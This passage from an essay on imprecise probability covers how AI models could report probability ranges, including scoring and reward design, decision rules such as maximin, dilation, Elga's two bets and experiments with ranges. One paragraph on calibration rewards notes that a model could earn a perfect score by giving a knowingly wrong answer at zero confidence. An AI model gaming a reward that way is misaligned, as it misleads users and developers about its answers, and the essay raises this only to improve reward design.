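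The mechanism's assumption about the forecaster is harder to defend. The forecaster has to treat a home win as 30 percent likely after one random draw and 70 percent likely after the other, even though the draw has nothing to do with the match. A forecaster might instead average over the draw separately for each result of the match. If the home team wins, the penalty for "30 to 70" is 0.49 or 0.09 depending on the draw, which averages 0.29. The average is the same if the team loses. The penalty for "50" is 0.25 in every case, so this forecaster will report "50", as the two-penalty argument predicts. The mechanism avoids that argument only for forecasters who resolve their own range in whatever way the decision-maker draws.

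### Rewards in training

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the reports that earn the most reward on average, so it averages over random draws too. Suppose the home team wins half of a large group of matches that the model cannot tell apart. A report's average penalty over the group is half its average penalty when the home team wins plus half its average penalty when it doesn't. The same calculation applies to tosses of a fair coin, so the best report for the coin is also the best report for the matches.

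| Training penalty for ranges | What the model learns to say about both the coin and the match |
|---|---|
| Average of the two ends' penalties, or a random draw of one end | "50" |
| The midpoint's penalty | Any range centered on 50 |
| Konek's rule with *k* = 0.7 | "30 to 70" |
| The better end's penalty | "0 to 100" |

In the third row, the developer sets the width by choosing *k*. In the second, the reward doesn't affect the width, which will depend on the model's earlier training or on chance.

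Calibration rewards have a simpler effect when the model reports a single probability. One possible reward adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Without the 1 for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

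Such a reward can make the single number more useful, but it does not train the model to report ranges. If a model's evidence supports anything from 30 to 50 percent, the model will learn to state how often such answers turn out right, perhaps 42 percent. The reward does not determine how wide a range the model will give if a user later asks for one.

Training can also remove signs of imprecision. If a model's separate probabilities for a home win and a home loss add up to less than 100 percent, the gap may come from an imprecise belief. After training against Dutch books, like that of Matta and colleagues, the two numbers should add up to 100 percent. That makes the model harder to exploit, but researchers would no longer see the gap that suggested a range.

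Forecasters already receive rewards for ranges when the range is for a quantity. Konek describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, teams submitted ranges for case numbers, hospitalizations and deaths to a public forecasting hub. The organizers scored them with the Winkler score at several levels of confidence and averaged the results. By November 2021, they were combining the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, giving more weight to those with stronger records. Singh and colleagues have a score for probability ranges, but they leave its use in machine learning to future research.

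Developers could borrow the hub's method by asking about groups of events. They could ask a model for a 90 percent range for the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and another for the number of wins by the first-named team in 100 matches between the same two unknown teams. An honest range for the coin is about 42 to 58. The range for the matches should be much wider, since one team may be far stronger. The Winkler score rewards honesty in both cases because someone can count the heads or wins. But this method requires repeated events that share the same unknown probability, and two teams rarely play each other 100 times.

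A looser check on groups would be easier to game. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. As the paper notes, the vacuous report, which gives 0 to 100 percent for every event, always passes. A developer could add a penalty for width, but a model that passes with "45 to 55 percent" on groups of 100 unrelated matches could pass with a much narrower range on groups of 10,000. The width would then reflect the size of the group rather than how much the model knows about each match.

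### Reporting truthfully without a reward

A scoring rule is meant to remove the incentive to misreport, but a model may have no such incentive. Most survey respondents aren't paid for accuracy either, and their answers are still informative. In the dementia module, people gave precise answers about long-term care more often once the interviewer had told them what to assume about dementia. GPT-5 mini's ranges in the letter puzzle narrowed as it saw more examples, even though it wasn't rewarded for this. Konek adds that misreporting is not always harmful. If fear of error makes a forecaster's ranges too wide to use, a rule that encourages narrower ranges might bring out useful information. Public health officials might instead want experts to give wider ranges, as if they worried more about error than they do.

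But among the French students who bet on colored chips, the ranges inferred from paid choices became much narrower after 100 draws, while the ranges they stated without payment often hardly changed. Without payment, the students had no reason to lie, but they also had little reason to think hard. A model's training may also reward wider or narrower ranges without anyone intending it. Ranges will shrink if graders prefer confident-sounding answers and grow if graders punish only misses.

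A more promising approach is to reward the range directly, without waiting for the outcome. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn with ten balls, three known to be red and seven that could be any color. A developer who accepts the evidential argument for imprecise belief can mark "30 to 100 percent" as the right answer for the chance of drawing a red ball, without drawing one. The impossibility results don't apply, because they concern scores that depend only on the report and the outcome. Eikema and colleagues similarly trained models to match their hedging to the spread of their own answers, which researchers can also measure without knowing the truth.

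The developer still has to decide which range is right. A precise Bayesian who gives each unknown ball an even chance of being red would mark "65" as the correct answer for the same urn. Most questions that users ask have no count of unknown balls from which to work out a range. The training would be useful only if a model that had learned to give honest ranges for urns also gave them for questions about matches and illnesses.

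## How a range changes a decision

Someone who receives an honest range still has to decide what to do. Giustinelli and colleagues give the simple case of a person deciding whether to buy long-term care insurance without knowing whether they will develop dementia. They would be better off insured if they develop it and better off keeping the premium if they don't. Dementia is the worse outcome whether or not they have insurance, and buying insurance doesn't change its probability.

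A person with a precise belief should buy if their probability of dementia is at or above a *decision threshold*, the probability at which the better of two actions changes. The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

threshold = cost of buying needlessly / (cost of buying needlessly + cost of lacking insurance when needed)

Suppose insurance leaves a healthy person 1 unit worse off and a person with dementia 9 units better off. The threshold for buying is then a dementia risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Someone who puts their risk at 15 percent should buy, and someone who puts it at 5 percent should not.

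### Choosing with a range of 0 to 20 percent

A person whose range is 0 to 20 percent can't apply this test directly, because some probabilities in the range favor buying and others don't. Giustinelli and colleagues consider two rules for such a person.

*Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst expected result over the range is best. Both actions have their worst expected result when the probability of dementia is highest. The person therefore acts as if that probability were 20 percent, and buys if the threshold is at most 20 percent.

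*Minimax regret* means choosing the action whose largest possible loss, compared with the better action, is smallest. In the example, the expected loss from the wrong action is 10 units times the gap between the probability and the threshold. Buying loses most if the probability is 0 percent, and not buying loses most if it is 20 percent. The person therefore buys if the threshold is at most 10 percent, halfway between the two.

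| Threshold | Certain of 0 percent | 0 to 20, minimax regret | 0 to 20, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Doesn't buy | Buys | Buys |
| 15 percent | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys |
| 25 percent | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

A person who is certain they won't get dementia never buys, because the insurance could only cost them money.

The range matters only when the threshold falls inside it. At a threshold of 25 percent, every probability from 0 to 20 percent favors not buying, so a point estimate of 10 percent would lead to the same choice. A user who knows their threshold may therefore need to know only whether the evidence puts the probability above it, puts it below, or does not settle which, rather than the endpoints of the model's range.

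Under these rules, a survey respondent's first number can also be a bad guide to what they will do. Of the people who gave a number and then a range, only slightly more than 10 percent had started with the midpoint of that range. If someone first said 30 and then "0 to 20", their first number would suggest that they would buy at a threshold of 25 percent, but neither rule would lead them to buy.

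### Rules that leave several options open

Maximin and minimax regret usually pick one action. Other rules only remove clearly worse options. *Maximality* removes an option if a single other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. *E-admissibility*, mentioned earlier as a less cautious alternative to interval dominance, keeps only the options that are best at some probability in the range.

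*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rules using an example in which a decision-maker must choose one of six options and a coin's chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent.

| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain over the range | When it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Heads above 67 percent |
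| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Heads below 40 percent |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Heads between 40 and 67 percent |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | Never; option 5 is always better |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Never, but no other option is always better |
| 6 | 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Never; option 1 is always better |

E-admissibility keeps the first three options, and maximality also keeps option 5. Maximin picks option 5 because its worst expected gain, 2.35, is the highest. Minimax regret picks it too.

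Yet option 5 isn't best at any probability. Someone who chose option 2 with a 20 percent chance and option 3 with an 80 percent chance would expect to gain 2.40 whichever way the coin landed. Troffaes suggests that this is a reason not to regard option 5 as optimal. If the decision-maker can randomize like this, maximality also rules out option 5.

With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. In the insurance case, if the threshold lies strictly inside the range, both rules allow the person to buy or not to buy. More evidence can help by shrinking the set of probabilities, because a smaller set never adds to the options these rules allow.

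Maximin usually recommends a choice even when the user knows nothing. Given a vacuous report of 0 to 100 percent, a maximin user buys the insurance at any threshold, even if it is very expensive and pays out very little. With the same report, a minimax regret user buys at thresholds up to 50 percent. These choices come from the user's attitude to bad results, since the report contains no information about dementia.

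### When one number is enough

A precise Bayesian does not need any of these rules. As with the single bets on coins earlier, only the mean of a second-order distribution matters for a single choice. Someone who considers a 5 percent and a 25 percent chance of dementia equally likely should act as if the chance were 15 percent, and so should buy if the threshold is 10 percent. This is a good argument for giving a single number to users who must choose now and want the best expected result, if the evidence supports a mean.

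The mean is not enough if the user can gather more evidence before choosing. Suppose a bet costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads. At a 50 percent chance of heads, the bet is worth only 0.50, so the user declines. But suppose the user may watch one toss before deciding. For the coin that nobody has tossed, with the evenly spread distribution Beta(1,1), the value of watching is easy to calculate:

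1. Half the time the toss lands heads, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 0.667. The user then bets and expects to gain 0.667 − 0.55 = 0.117.
2. The other half of the time it lands tails, and the chance of heads falls to 0.333. The user declines and gains nothing.
3. The average gain is 0.5 × 0.117 = 0.058.

For the coin with a long record, Beta(50,50), seeing one head raises the chance of heads only to 0.505. The user would decline the bet whatever the toss showed, so watching it is worth nothing. They would have to see 12 heads in a row before the bet became worth taking.

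| Coin | Chance of heads after one head | Value of watching one toss |
|---|---|---|
| Long record | 0.505 | 0 |
| Never tossed | 0.667 | 0.058 |
| Trick coin, 10 or 90 percent | 0.820 | 0.135 |

If watching cost 0.10, only the trick coin would be worth watching. A user couldn't see this if the model reported "50 percent" for all three, and even ranges might not distinguish the last two.

The value of evidence also depends on the threshold. If the bet cost 0.90, watching one toss would be worth nothing for any of these coins, because even a head would not make the bet worth taking. A user deciding whether to investigate further therefore needs to know what they might find and how much it would change the probability.

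For a precise Bayesian, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. This theorem goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to some kinds of uncertain evidence. The theorem is plausible in the example because a user who watches the toss can still make the choice they would have made without watching.

### Evidence that widens a range

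The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates dilation, the widening of a range after new evidence, with an example by the philosopher Roger White. The example also works with the match between two unknown teams. Suppose the teams played last night, and a user's range for a win by the first-named team is 15 to 85 percent. A friend who knows the result paints over both faces of a fair coin to hide which is heads, then writes the winner's name on the heads side and the loser's name on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the first-named team's name facing up.

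Before looking, the user gives heads a chance of exactly 50 percent. After looking, the user knows that the coin landed heads if the first-named team won and tails if it lost, so the chance of heads is now the chance that this team won, which is 15 to 85 percent. The range would have been the same if the other name had come up, so the user knows in advance that looking will widen the range.

Strange as this seems, the team's name is evidence about how the fair coin landed for anyone who doesn't give the team exactly a 50 percent chance of having won. A forecaster who gives the team 85 percent should take its name as good evidence of heads, and one who gives it 15 percent should take it as good evidence of tails. The two agree about the coin before looking and disagree afterwards, without either making a mistake. A credal set that contains both opinions therefore has to widen once the name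 is seen.

White also objects that people who know what they will believe tomorrow should already believe it today. If the range for heads will be 15 to 85 percent whatever happens, it should be 15 to 85 percent now, not exactly 50. The encyclopedia replies that the two possible future beliefs are different credal sets, which the range alone doesn't show because it is the same for both. The forecaster who would move to 85 percent on seeing one name would move to 15 on seeing the other, and these average to 50.

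Dilation can still affect a user's decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the friend's coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, a maximin user values the ticket at 50 cents and buys it, for an expected gain of 10 cents. After looking, the same user values it at 15 cents and declines, whichever name came up. A user who foresees this would pay up to 10 cents not to see the coin, unless they could commit to buying the ticket anyway.

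Good's theorem therefore doesn't hold in general for imprecise beliefs. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show this for the plausible decision theories. They prefer theories that only permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that sometimes require them to avoid it. E-admissibility, for instance, would allow the user to buy or decline the ticket after looking, so looking would not necessarily cost them the 10 cents.

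Dilation is also a reason not to use the width of a range alone to decide when to investigate. A range can be narrow because of the symmetry of a fair coin rather than a large amount of evidence, and the next piece of information may widen it. A user who asks a model for a range could also ask which finding would change it most, and in which direction.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise beliefs, because such beliefs lead to problems with choosing. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is a range from 10 to 80 percent. They know a bookmaker will offer them two bets, one immediately after the other.

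| | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational person who cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming, and doesn't change their mind about the rain will accept at least one. Rejecting both earns nothing, while accepting both earns $5 for certain.
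2. If imprecise beliefs can be rational, there must be an acceptable rule for choosing with them.
3. An acceptable rule must forbid rejecting both bets, but must not set an exact price for every bet.
4. No acceptable rule does this.
5. So imprecise beliefs are never perfectly rational.

Precise beliefs satisfy the first premise. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60 percent, and Bet B if it is above 40 percent, so at least one of them is worth taking at any probability. But the range from 10 to 80 percent contains both thresholds. Someone who judges each bet separately by E-admissibility or maximality is therefore permitted to reject Bet A and then Bet B.

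The requirement about prices in the third premise is aimed at rules such as acting on the midpoint of the range. Under that rule, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45, because the midpoint here is 45 percent. If the evidence can't justify a belief of exactly 45 percent, Elga sees no reason it should justify a price of exactly $45.

Elga rejects three more proposals for the fourth premise. Under the first, rejecting Bet A narrows the person's range to 60 to 80 percent, which makes Bet B attractive. But then someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. The second proposal requires people to make plans and keep to them, and the third requires them to avoid irrational sequences of choices. Elga replies to both that once the person has rejected Bet A, Bet B has the same consequences as it would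 if nobody had offered Bet A. If the person cares only about money, the earlier offer shouldn't affect what they may do now.

Several philosophers, including Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, have replied that Elga overlooked some decision rules. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through this reply for maximin. Offered alone, Bet A has a worst expected result of −$5 and Bet B of −$7.50, so a maximin user would reject either. The result changes when they know that both are coming:

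- If they have accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees $5. Rejecting it would leave them with Bet A alone and a worst expected result of −$5, so they accept.
- If they have rejected Bet A, Bet B is on its own, and they reject it.
- When they choose whether to accept Bet A, they are therefore really choosing between a certain $5 and nothing. They accept Bet A, and then Bet B.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that maximin escapes the argument, but points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the coin example.

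Mahtani objects more generally that the reply works only if people can predict how they will respond to Bet B, and people with imprecise beliefs typically can't. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet to someone with an imprecise belief, loses the betting slip, and returns five minutes later with the same offer. The person might accept the first time and refuse the second, on a whim, so they couldn't predict at the start what they would do at the end.

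This objection is stronger against maximin as a description of how people choose than as advice. Someone who has resolved to follow maximin, or a computer program that applies it to a stated range, can predict the later choice. A language model choosing without a fixed rule probably could not, because models have chosen inconsistently between bets.

Other philosophers question the first premise or the conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they defend rules that permit but don't require people to reject both bets. The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules wouldn't show that imprecise probabilities are a bad model of belief. Similar sequences cause trouble for anyone who thinks some goods are incomparable, but that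 seems too weak a reason to conclude that all goods are comparable.

Elga's pair of bets may not settle the matter. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) offers another rule that gives the intuitive answer for these bets, but it also presents a more complex sequence that is harder for imprecise believers to handle.

The example shows that even someone who accepts ranges should consider linked decisions together. A user who asked a model about each bet in a separate conversation, and refused each because of the wide range, would miss a certain gain of $5. The user could find this gain by adding up the payoffs first, which doesn't require a probability.

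### How people respond to ranges and conflicting forecasts

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, tested how people use ranges in practice. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine a possible loss of €1,000 and showed them two experts' forecasts of its probability. Each student then chose repeatedly between this risk and a certain loss, which the software adjusted until it found the amount the student considered equally bad.

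| Forecasts | Average equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|
| Both experts say 10 percent | €146 |
| Both experts say 0 to 20 percent | €221 |
| One expert says 0 percent, the other 20 percent | €102 |

The midpoint is 10 percent in every row, but the students would give up more than twice as much to avoid the loss when both experts gave a range as when the experts disagreed. Earlier experiments were mixed on whether people treat these two kinds of forecast differently.

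Baillon and colleagues also converted the choices into matching probabilities. On average, students treated "0 to 20 percent" like a known chance of 19 percent, and "80 to 100 percent" like a known chance of 86 percent. Maximin would predict 20 and 100, since the worst case is the highest probability of a loss. Using the midpoints would give 10 and 90. Neither rule fits both results, and neither does α-maxmin with a fixed ambiguity attitude. The ranges seem to have made students distinguish less sharply between likely and unlikely losses.

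A second experiment, with 61 students in Rotterdam after two exclusions, produced similar averages of 16 and 86 percent for the ranges. These students also gave their own best estimates of the probability, which for ranges agreed with the midpoints. So "0 to 20 percent" affected their choices without changing their best estimates. Two users could therefore have the same best estimate and still act differently, so a single number may not be enough to predict a user's decision.

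Baillon and colleagues suggest that when experts' forecasts conflict, people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. In the first experiment, students treated "0 percent" and "20 percent" from different experts like a known chance of 6 percent, closer to the expert who ruled the loss out. The second experiment supports this explanation only weakly. The corresponding matching probabilities no longer differed detectably from the midpoints, and when one expert said 80 percent and the other 100, the students' average estimate was 91 percent, close to the midpoint of 90.

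If users respond to AI forecasts as the Paris students did, developers could influence their decisions without changing the forecasts. Suppose one model gives a 0 percent chance of a loss and another gives 20 percent. An application that displays "0 to 20 percent" might lead users to buy more insurance than one that lists the two forecasts separately.

However, the students received a fixed fee, and none of the losses were real. The display may also have contributed, since the students saw ranges as a pie chart whose slices slowly changed size and conflicting forecasts as two still charts. The experiments didn't measure trust or accuracy. They also concerned invented experts, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would treat advice from a model.

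Some AI systems give users a set of possible answers instead of a probability range. On multiple-choice questions, Manchingal and colleagues' five-adapter system returned 1.1 to 1.5 options on average, and these included the right answer 89 to 98 percent of the time. How much such a set helps a person depends on what they can add to it.

In the earlier invented question, the adapters' average probabilities were 60 percent for A, 28 for B and 12 for C, and the system returned "A or B". Suppose those averages are accurate. A user who knows nothing about the subject and picks between A and B at random will be right 44 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for accepting A. A user who knows the subject will do better choosing from the set than accepting A if they choose correctly in at least 69 percent of the cases where the set contains the right answer. So measuring how often a set includes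 the right answer isn't enough to show that the set helps people.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving people a point report, a range, or both for the same set of real events, and paying them for good decisions. The decision threshold should fall inside the range for some events and outside it for others. Researchers could then compare how much money people made, how far they trusted the forecasts, and whether they paid for more information when it was worth the price.

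### The cost of a wide range

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that imprecise beliefs lead to paralysis, because they leave people unable to compare their options. The encyclopedia replies that this is intended, since the evidence may not show which option is better. The reply is reasonable as an account of belief, but someone deciding whether to buy insurance can't stay undecided indefinitely, because putting off the purchase leaves them uninsured.

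If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the share of users whose threshold falls inside a range equals the range's width. A range of 0 to 20 percent leaves 20 percent of users without a clear answer about which action is better, a range of 15 to 85 percent leaves 70 percent without one, and the vacuous report of 0 to 100 percent leaves everyone without one. A developer who doubled the width of every range to be safe would double the number of these users, as long as the wider ranges stayed between 0 and 100 percent.

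Real thresholds aren't spread evenly. People insure against unlikely disasters, so many of their thresholds may lie between 0 and 20 percent. For them, "0 to 20" could be less useful than "60 to 100", although the second range is twice as wide.

A point report always implies a choice, but if a user's threshold falls inside the honest range, that choice depends on a number the evidence doesn't single out. The possible loss is small if the range is narrow. With the insurance costs above, a range of 0 to 20 percent and a threshold of 10 percent, either action is at most 1 unit worse in expectation than the other, so learning which probability in the range was right could be worth at most 1 unit. With the vacuous report, buying could still be at most 1 unit worse, but not buying could be 9 units worse.

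A range can therefore guide a user even when it doesn't settle the choice, by limiting how much a wrong choice could cost. Most users would need help with this calculation. A model given the costs could do it for them and say, for example, "The evidence doesn't settle whether you should buy, but the most you could lose is smaller if you do."

A model could also report a best guess together with the range, as Lyon's account of vague belief would allow. Someone who must act immediately could use the best guess, while someone with more time could use the range to judge whether to look for more evidence. But if the model's evidence doesn't favor any number, the best guess is arbitrary, and users may give it more weight than it deserves. So the model would need to be able to give the range alone in such cases.
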